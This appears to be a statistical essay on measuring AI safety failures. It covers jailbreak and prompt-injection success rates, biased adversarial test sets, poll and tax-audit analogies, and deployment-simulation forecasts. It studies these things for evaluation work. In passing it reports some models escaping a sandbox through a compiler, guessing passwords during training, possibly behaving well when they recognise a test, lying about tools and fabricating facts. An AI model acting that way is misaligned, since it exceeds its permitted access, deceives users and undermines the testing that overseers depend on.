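The formula also assumes that every try has the same odds, and real attacks don't behave that way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong prompt injections, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

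| Attempts | Reported success | Success if independent at 4.7% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

We would expect the shortfall at 100 attempts if some targets are easy and others nearly impossible. If attacks always succeeded on 5% of targets and never on the rest, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt or a thousand. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by letting the probability of success vary between requests. The simple formula still works with the average probability for a stream of unrelated requests, but it overstates how quickly successes accumulate when an attacker keeps trying the same request.

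So two models can have the same success rate with one try but very different rates with 100. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success rate against number of tries.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Researchers usually summarise these tests with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked, and use it to rank models or attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support these rankings. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, the tester has to state what counts as success, which distribution the requests come from, and what resources and information the attacker has. Two rates are comparable if their probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate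 measures its probability accurately ("measurement validity").

A comparison lacks conceptual coherence when its two numbers measure different things, as when a medical trial compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a 2023 study of two attacks on Llama 2. The new attack, which varied the model's sampling settings, scored 89%, and the established one, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, scored 31%. But the new attack generated 392 answers per request and counted as a success if any of them worked, while the established attack generated only one. An attack that works 1% of the time would score 98% with 392 independent tries, so these results don't show which attack is better.

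To measure the effect of repeated tries alone, the researchers put 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a high randomness setting and no other attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful attack. In the study that published those requests, the best of 17 attacks had a success rate of 88% on the same model, and most stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that a sophisticated attack may add little to asking repeatedly.

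Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts each one got. Against the Vicuna model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 64% to 32%. They then gave the story attack five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, and the story attack won by 66% to 16%. They used only 50 requests and did not repeat the experiment, but the gap between the attacks shifted by 82 points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

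Prompts can make a measurement invalid. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, a model clearly could not answer one without breaking OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine, so answering those two doesn't make a model unsafe.

The judge can also distort a comparison between models if it makes different mistakes on each. In a constructed example, two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

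### Prompts chosen because one model failed them

Even with the same prompts, the same number of tries and a perfect judge, a comparison is unfair if the tester chose the prompts by attacking one of the models. Take 10,000 prompts. Model A fails on 100 of them with probability 0.5 and on the rest with probability 0.01. The tester runs A once on every prompt, keeps the ones it fails, and then runs A again on those:

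| | Prompts | Chance that A fails | Kept after the first run | Failures on the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's weak spots | 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| The rest | 9,900 | 1% | 99 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.49% | 149 | 26 |

On the rerun, A fails 17% of the kept prompts. Model B is exactly as safe as A and also has 100 weak spots, but they are unrelated to A's. The prompts were kept because A failed them, so B fails them at only its usual rate of about 1.5% and looks 12 times safer. If the tester had attacked B instead, A would look 12 times safer. Starting with a million prompts, the tester would keep 14,900 and get the same two percentages.

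The same set would make a useless patch look effective. It includes only the 149 prompts that A failed on the first run, so the initial failure rate is 100%. If engineers applied a patch that changed nothing and ran the set again, the failure rate would drop to 17%.

Adding the prompts that B fails makes the set fair to both models. Each fails about 9.5% of the combined set, so the comparison is right, but both rates are about six times too high. A tester could also choose prompts by attacking a third model, but this works only if its failures overlap equally with those of A and B, which is doubtful if the same company trained A and the third model.

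Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, observed this effect in tests of language understanding. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the questions it found easy, then ranked all 18 on the remaining questions. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the filtering model came from the same pretrained model. The strongest filters also made the rankings unstable. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but afterwards they all scored around 35% to 45%, so a few questions could change the order.

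Filtering also favoured questions that human annotators had disagreed on. Similarly, a tester who keeps whatever a judge marks as a failure will keep some of the judge's mistakes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks that people submitted in public competitions, and that the models targeted in those competitions tend to score worse on it. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison.

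The remaining success rates still depend on which attacks are in the set. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. The figure was 4.8% in the later system card, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. The later test also sent some requests to an older model for safety reasons, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

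### What a clean result is worth

When a test finds no failures, the tester has to decide how reassuring that is. Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model fails at some worrying rate p₁, or at an acceptable rate p₀, which in most of the calculations is half of p₁. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean run divides the odds by nearly 14. If it is 0.1%, a clean run divides them by only 1.3. Kaur works out how many clean prompts a tester would need:

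| Worrying rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, which is plenty for common failures but far too few for rare ones. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks have some value, but that for the rarest harms the field should rely on other kinds of evidence rather than ask for bigger benchmarks.

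Kaur also finds that above a certain worrying rate, 0.133% for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a worrying rate of 1%, we would expect about five failures from the worrying model and two or three from the acceptable one, so a single failure is itself evidence of safety, though weaker evidence than no failures. A single failure is both evidence against the model and weaker evidence than a clean result only at worrying rates between 0.133% and about 0.27%.

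These failure rates depend on the attack as well as the model. For attacks in general, Kaur replaces p₁ and p₀ with q₁, the probability that a testing procedure finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀, the probability that it finds one if the model is acceptable. A clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁), and finding a failure multiplies them by q₁/q₀. Here are three procedures that all succeed against 90% of unsafe models:

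| q₁ | q₀ | A clean result divides the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The last procedure breaks nearly everything, so its result doesn't show whether this particular model is unsafe. If the worrying failure rate is 0.1%, one clean run of the first procedure is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. The difference between q₁ and q₀ therefore matters more than the attack success rate, which doesn't show that difference when reported alone.

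Testers can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a model they know has the problem. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder, because testers need a model they know is acceptable.

### The assumption of independent trials

Kaur calculates sample sizes assuming independent trials. Prompts written from a shared template are not independent, so a clean result is less reassuring than it looks. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. If the worrying failure rate is 1%, 153 clean results are enough to halve the odds that the model fails at that rate, but not to divide them by ten. Kaur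 treats the correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

Adaptive attacks reduce the number of independent trials even further. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one in response to the last answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if something affects every trial at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well throughout. An unsafe model will then produce a clean result at least 10% of the time, however many prompts the tester sends, so a clean result cannot divide the odds that the model is unsafe by more than ten. Kaur makes the related argument that if a model settles on a single strategy once it detects a test, that choice limits how much all its answers together can reveal.

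### The case for adversarial testing

The best reason to test a model with adversarial prompts is that one reproducible failure proves the model can fail that way, no matter how many other transcripts are clean. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism.

Adversarial prompting can find rare failures with far fewer transcripts than random sampling. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, an auditor would need to read about 30 million random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a tester who guesses the right prompt needs only one. On a service with a billion conversations a month, the same failure would happen about 100 times a month, which could be disastrous if the harm is severe.

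Tests can also expose failures that nobody was looking for. One of Anthropic's partners gave Fable 5.1 an isolated environment and a compiler that ran outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its earlier results, found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, and fixed the vulnerability, without needing to know how often the failure occurred.

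Once testers suspect a problem, they can build a test for it. While training the model behind Fable 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password, and that training was rewarding models for getting past it. It built new tasks with the same obstacle, and every model it tried attempted to guess login details in 100% of runs. Anthropic then audited its computer-use training tasks and temporarily removed about half of them from future training.

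That 100% is a valid rate for tasks with a login screen and no password. To estimate the rate in real use, an auditor would have to measure how often such tasks occur in real traffic. If they make up one task in 10,000, and the model behaves the same way in them as it did in the test, they would account for password guessing in about 0.01% of all tasks. Any guessing in other situations would add to that figure.

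For security, the average failure rate over ordinary use may be the wrong measure, because an attacker picks the prompt and can reuse one that works. Anthropic gives the example of a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every AI agent that summarises it. The relevant measure is how much effort it takes to find such an email. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also uses attackers that adapt to the model's responses. These attackers can practise on the test scenarios themselves and make many attempts, which real attackers usually can't. Their success rate therefore probably overstates what equally skilled attackers would achieve in practice, but it is not an upper limit, since somebody may invent a better attack.

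Failed attacks have the same limitation. Willison (2026) discusses a public prompt-injection challenge with 6,000 failed attempts and warns that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of further attempts of the same kind below 0.05%, but it could not bound the success rate of a new kind of attack. Opus 5's clean record in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder also reports, would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate in similar scenarios.

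The number of failures an adversarial search finds depends on how good the search is. One search might find five failures in 10,000 tries, and a better one might find 500 in the same model. Testers can convert either count into a failure rate for real use only if they know how much more often the search draws each prompt than users do, and can reweight the results accordingly. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations, even targeted ones, could characterise them well, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

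## Large biased samples checked against a known truth

Nobody can look up how often a deployed AI system misbehaves, so an audit of flagged transcripts can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Pollsters and health researchers can sometimes check their estimates against an official count published after the survey.

### The 2016 US presidential election

In the weeks before the 2016 election, pollsters published as many as 50 polls in a single day. Meng guessed that all the polls from those weeks together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, and estimated that about 400 randomly chosen voters would have measured Donald Trump's share equally well.

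To get there, Meng needed ρ, the correlation between answering a survey and voting for Trump. In Meng's identity, ρ is the only quantity that the official results don't supply, so after an election anyone can solve for it:

ρ = (survey share − official share) / (σ × √((1 − f)/f))

Meng did this with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people recruited mostly from panels that anyone could join. Public voter files confirmed that 35,829 of them had voted. Meng compared Trump's share among these voters with his official share in each state and Washington DC. The values of ρ were almost all negative and averaged about −0.005. For Hillary Clinton they centred on zero, so the same sample was much worse for estimating Trump's share than hers.

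Putting ρ = −0.005 and f = 0.01 into the formula for effective sample size gives

0.01 / (0.99 × 0.005²) ≈ 400

The margin of error is then about 5 points, whereas 2.3 million random responses would have a margin below 0.1 points. A slight difference in response rates is enough to cause this. If 1.05% of other voters answer a poll but only 0.95% of Trump voters do, a tied race will show Trump at 47.5%. By comparison, the hypothetical detector in the flagging example was 80 times as likely to pick a bad transcript as a good one.

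The figure of 400 is only a rough illustration. Meng took ρ from one survey's raw data and applied it to a much larger pool of polls, most of which weight their results. By the same identity, a ρ of −0.005 implies an error of more than ten points in a sample as small as that survey's 35,829 confirmed voters, so Meng in effect assumed that the pooled polls were far more representative than the survey. The correlation also reflects some wrong answers, since respondents could say they were undecided and then vote for Trump. Even if the gap in response rates were a tenth as large, the 2.3 million responses would be only as accurate as 40,000 random ones, a 98% reduction in effective sample size.

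If ρ is similar everywhere, the error measured in standard errors should grow with the square root of the number of voters, which gives a slope of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. Meng found a slope of 0.44 for Trump, with a standard error of 0.09, and this result doesn't depend on the pooled polls. The usual 95% intervals contained Trump's true share only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, which all had few voters.

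### COVID-19 vaccination surveys

In spring 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with the CDC's count:

| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Error in May 2021 | Error if the CDC count was off by 5% |
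|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points | 14 to 20 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to households | 14 points | 11 to 17 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited by post | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 points |

According to Harvard (2021), the Delphi–Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70% by the end of May, when the true figure was 53%. Its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the researchers' graph. Its 250,000 weekly responses gave less information about the April vaccination rate than ten random responses would have. The Axios–Ipsos survey had much wider intervals, which contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

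Both large surveys started with a random draw. Facebook drew from its active users, and the Census Bureau drew from the 81% of households on its address list for which it had a phone number or email address. People missing from those lists could not take part, and people who received an invitation could ignore it.

The odds formula for flagged transcripts gives a rough estimate of how strong the selection was. A vaccinated adult would have to be about twice as likely as an unvaccinated one to end up in the weighted sample for a true rate of 53% to produce an estimate of 70%. With the same ratio, a true rate of 5% would produce an estimate of about 10%. The error would therefore grow from 5 points to 17 as more people got vaccinated, even if nobody's willingness to answer changed. The real errors also grew, from a few points in January.

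Delphi–Facebook's researchers had said their survey was meant for comparisons over time and between places, not for single estimates. But both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Their rankings of the states were also poor, at least at first. The correlation between Delphi–Facebook's ranking and the CDC's was only 0.31 in March, though it rose to 0.78 in May. An auditor who tracks flagged transcripts over time without changing the flag could similarly get the direction of a trend right but its size wrong.

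### What weighting repaired

Delphi–Facebook weighted its responses to match the population by age, gender, state and some other variables, but not by education or race. Even after weighting, only 21% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. People with less education were less likely to be vaccinated, so underrepresenting them pushed the estimate up.

The sample's education mix explains only part of the error, though. Delphi–Facebook's late-March estimate was 11 points too high, and correcting the mix would have lowered it by roughly 3 points, based on the vaccination rates that the Census survey found at each level of education.

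The Census survey did weight by education and race. Weighting raised the share of respondents with no education beyond high school from 14% to 39%, matching the population, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. This was most likely because vaccinated people were more willing to respond than unvaccinated people with the same education and race. The weights could not correct for that difference, just as weighting by length could not correct the flagged pool.

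Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one March wave of the small survey, Axios–Ipsos, using worse weights based only on age and gender. Its estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook at the time. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos recruited its panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. Only 21 respondents in that wave came from this group, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point.

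Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a large Facebook-based survey was off by 37 points on average, while a survey about a tenth of its size was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for adults under 60. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 of the surveys were off by more than chance could explain. Most of those 29 overestimated vaccination, but five underestimated it, so subtracting the same amount from each would not have corrected them all.

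### Random and targeted tax audits

Tax auditing is the closest parallel to flagging. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) most often chooses whom to audit by scoring tax returns with a formula that predicts which ones contain errors. These audits bring in money, but the results depend on how many returns the IRS audits and which ones it picks.

The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that audits brought in about $10 billion in fiscal year 2024 and $6.5 billion in 2025. Over the same period, the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff and began about 30% fewer audits of individuals. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that audit revenue had risen 41% the year before, when the agency had been hiring. Anyone using audit revenue to measure cheating would conclude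 that cheating had risen sharply and then dropped.

To measure compliance, the IRS audits a separate random sample through its National Research Program. It divides returns into groups by characteristics such as income and self-employment, then draws at random within each group. The IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023) tells examiners to record every adjustment, however small and whether it favours the taxpayer or the government, because one return can represent thousands of others. Returns with no errors matter as much as those with large ones. The IRS also uses the sample to update its scoring formula, which has to distinguish accurate returns from inaccurate ones. An AI company could likewise use randomly drawn transcripts to improve its detector.

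The IRS uses the random audits to help estimate the "tax gap", the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, puts it at $496 billion a year for 2014–2016, about 15% of the tax owed. More than half of that, $278 billion, came from individuals underreporting their income tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS does not use its targeted audits to estimate this part.

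Examiners missed some errors even though the returns were selected at random. The audits alone supported a figure of $145 billion, which the IRS raised to $278 billion by comparing examiners with one another and estimating what the best of them would have found on every return. The corrected figure could be too low if all examiners miss the same schemes, or too high if some report errors that aren't there. An AI judge that overlooks half of all deception would similarly undercount it, even in a random sample of transcripts.

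Random audits are also slow and expensive. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022, and its figure for 2021 assumed that compliance hadn't changed. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reports that the next update is late. According to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026), the latest official figure in November 2026 was still the one for 2022, which was $606 billion after late payments and enforcement. Without newer random audits, it's hard to tell whether the staffing cuts have affected compliance.

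The research sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2021. The IRS now draws 1,500 of them in a way that gives every return a chance of selection, and picks the other 2,500 because a model predicts they will yield large adjustments. Officials told GAO that the smaller sample will make the tax gap estimate less certain, and that they are looking for ways to add data from ordinary audits.

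Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS researchers, tested how much revenue an agency would give up by keeping its estimate honest. They treated past random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated choosing 600 returns a year, with random selection for the first two years:

| How returns were chosen | Extra tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits finding under $200 |
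|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted adjustment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 90% highest predicted, 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, with riskier returns more likely | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

In the second and third rows, a model trained on the audited returns predicted the adjustment for every return in the population. This method is more sophisticated than averaging the audited returns, but its estimate was still off by 16% when the agency selected only the returns with the highest predictions.

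The last design, a probability sample, found nearly as much money as pure targeting and had almost no bias. But its estimates varied so much that a single one would typically have been further from the truth than the biased estimate. A larger sample would reduce that variation. The 90/10 mix had the smallest error overall, but its bias is not guaranteed to stay small elsewhere, which Henderson and colleagues consider unacceptable for many government uses.

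### Where AI logs differ

Unlike a pollster, a company that runs an AI system holds the complete log and can draw from it at random. No one has to agree to take part, so the unwillingness to respond that biased the polls doesn't arise. The IRS can likewise sample at random from the returns people file, but this misses people who never file. Its audits also burden honest taxpayers, whereas a judge can read a thousand random transcripts without taking up any users' time.

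The company can estimate the true rate from a random sample, without waiting for an official count. It can then compare that estimate with the rate in its flagged pool and calculate ρ for its own detector.

The company's task is harder because the failure it wants to measure is rare. About half of American adults had received a vaccine dose by May 2021, so 1,000 random responses would have been enough to estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts is far too small to estimate the rate of a rare failure.

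The log may also have gaps. OpenAI left some users out of its ChatGPT deception study, and they may use the product differently. Like the households the Census Bureau couldn't text or email, these users had no chance of entering the sample. Outside researchers who rely on donated conversations face the same problem as the pollsters.

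## Chosen prompts compared with ordinary traffic from the same models

OpenAI has published two failure rates for several of its models. One comes from prompts it chose because earlier models had handled them badly, and the other comes from a random sample of ChatGPT conversations. For some of these models, it has also measured how often they failed in real use after release. Those later measurements can be used to check the earlier rates, as official counts were for the polls and vaccination surveys, although an AI judge made them.

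### Two harassment rates for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5's two harassment rates, 17.8% on the Challenging Prompts and an estimated 0.056% of turns in ordinary traffic, can both be right. If one ordinary turn in 318 resembled a Challenging Prompt, and GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of those turns and no others, its overall rate would be 0.056%.

The two figures serve different purposes. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report released with the model, that it built the Challenging Prompts because models had nearly stopped failing its older tests. A test that every model passes can't show whether the next one is better. On the harassment prompts, the failure rate went from 29.4% for GPT-5.1 to 19.0%, 21.0% and then 17.8% for its successors, so these prompts can still measure progress.

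OpenAI piloted representative estimates of disallowed content in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), mainly to check for large regressions. A company can also use them to predict roughly how many bad replies to expect. On a service with a billion turns a month, a rate of 0.056% would mean 560,000 bad replies, while applying the 17.8% rate would give 178 million. The estimate covers the model without the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected fewer violations in actual use.

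The pilot forecast for GPT-5.4 was that 0.047% of outputs would break the harassment rule. After release, Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 0.063%, so the forecast was about a quarter too low. The failure rate on the Challenging Prompts was 331 times that measured rate.

A judge that misgrades one kind of request can also distort the whole score on a chosen set, because that kind can make up a large part of a set built from hard cases. GPT-5.5's failure rate on the hate prompts appeared to be 13.2%, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

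### Conversations that users flagged

In OpenAI's factuality test on user-flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. If we take that literally, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a 23% improvement on anything higher would exceed 100%. At least 19% were therefore wrong, which is plausible for conversations picked because they contained errors but says little about ordinary ones. (If OpenAI means that errors per claim fell by 23%, this limit doesn't apply.)

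Even the comparison between models tends to favour the newer one, because users reported the mistakes of particular older models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) allows for this by counting both repeats of the reported error and factual errors of any kind. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so counting only repeats would have overestimated the improvement.

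OpenAI's jailbreak tests have the same problem. For GPT-6 Astra, the company used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given how it obtained the prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. They test whether Astra can resist attacks other than those it was trained on, but including them doesn't make the set fair to the older models.

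### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company can't sample a new model's traffic before releasing it. Williams and colleagues therefore replay conversations from the previous model, in a method they call deployment simulation:

1. They draw user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that user message, and delete everything after it.
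2. The new model writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each known kind, the researchers write instructions for an AI judge and then freeze them. The share of replies that the judge marks is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge applies the same instructions to the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

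They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 were disallowed content and most of the other nine were forms of deception. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but worked retrospectively for three earlier releases. The method simulates one reply per conversation, because simulating several hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

In the notation used for adversarial prompts, let P_old(x) be the share of prompt x in the old model's traffic and P_new(x) its share after the release. Let f(x) be the new model's chance of failing on x in the product, and g(x) its chance of failing in the replay. Then

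rate after release = Σ P_new(x) f(x)

forecast = Σ P_old(x) g(x)

The forecast is exact if users keep asking for the same things and the replay behaves like the product. The Challenging Prompts replace P_old with weights that favour failures, and improving the replay would not correct for that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists this selection bias as one of three weaknesses of traditional tests, along with gaps in coverage and models' tendency to recognise when they are being tested.

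Using the same judge throughout makes the forecast and the outcome comparable, but both include that judge's mistakes, so they can agree and still differ from the true rate.

### Did the failure rate go up or down?

Williams and colleagues first compared how well the simulation and the Challenging Prompts predict whether a failure will become more or less common. They had Challenging Prompts for nine categories of disallowed content and looked at three successive releases, giving 27 changes. In 13 of these, the rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13, and the Challenging Prompts did so for seven. Among the 14 smaller changes, the Challenging Prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight.

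The Challenging Prompts missed these six large changes:

| Category | Release | Real traffic, per 100,000 turns | Challenging Prompts, failure rate | Simulation, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 53.0 to 88.7 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 56.2 to 37.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to 5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 26.1 to 14.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 24.9 to 15.9 | 2.1% to 2.9% | 26.2 to 15.9 |
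| Extremism | GPT-5 to 5.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0% to 0% | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 2.0 to 0.8 | 0% to 0% | 1.9 to 1.3 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0% to 0% | 0.8 to 1.3 |

Someone relying on the Challenging Prompts would have expected GPT-5.2 to produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but in real traffic it produced 67% more. Both results can be true. Suppose conversations like those in the set make up one turn in 1,000. They would then account for 6.6 of GPT-5.1's 53.0 failures per 100,000 turns, and 3.9 of GPT-5.2's 88.7. Failures on the other turns, which the Challenging Prompts don't cover, would have risen from 46.4 to 84.8. Training a model to handle the known hard cases could easily produce this pattern.

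The simulation got sexual content wrong as well, even though it used ordinary conversations. It predicted a fall from 56.2 to 37.8, so unrepresentative prompts can't be the only reason the direction was hard to predict.

Extremism accounts for three of the six misses. None of the four models failed any extremism prompt, so the test could not detect a change in either direction, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the Challenging Prompts seven out of ten, a difference too small to show that one method is better.

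The simulation's success on extremism also depends on very few cases. If each simulation for the earlier models used about 200,000 conversations, like the samples from those deployments, then the forecasts of 0.7 and 1.3 per 100,000, which include a small statistical correction that keeps them above zero, correspond to about one and two flagged replies. One extra flagged reply could turn a predicted rise into a tie. Still, a set of prompts that no model fails can't be used to predict a rise, and GPT-5.4's real rate of 4.6 per 100,000 was more than five times GPT-5.2's.

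### How close were the predicted rates?

The next table gives the results for GPT-5.4 in all nine categories. The last three columns are failures per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Estimate derived from Challenging Prompts | Simulation forecast | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
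| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The failure rate on the Challenging Prompts is about 61 times the rate in real traffic for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so dividing every score by the same number can't correct them. The scores also put the categories in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 failed the violence prompts more than twice as often as the sexual ones, but in real traffic it produced eight times as much disallowed sexual content as graphic violence.

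To give the Challenging Prompts a fairer chance, Williams and colleagues converted the scores into real-world rates. For each category they used the scores and real rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to fit

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

and then put in GPT-5.4's score. This removes most of the bias. The resulting estimates, in the third column, are closer to the real rate than the simulation's for harassment, violence and self-harm. But the conversion has only three data points from which to fit two parameters, and it works badly when a model fails none of the prompts, as with non-violent wrongdoing. It also requires the real rates for earlier models, so it can't replace representative sampling.

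The simulation was better in the other six categories. The researchers had registered a formal comparison in advance, using a score that measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were correct. The result depends on which version of the analysis we use:

| Version | Categories in which the simulation beat the Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 7 of 9 | 0.135 |
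| Forecasts revised after release, before anyone saw the outcomes | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final version, with errors corrected after they saw the outcomes | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The revision in the second row came from making the replay more realistic. The later correction fixed a mistake that had made the estimates from the Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. The final p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that the result is no longer confirmatory, because they changed the analysis after they knew the answers. It is still decent evidence in favour of the simulation.

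### Assuming that nothing will change

An even simpler forecast assumes that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline over all 20 categories, but it didn't. It did better in 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). They had also mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting this made the baseline stronger.

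The average depends heavily on a few behaviours:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
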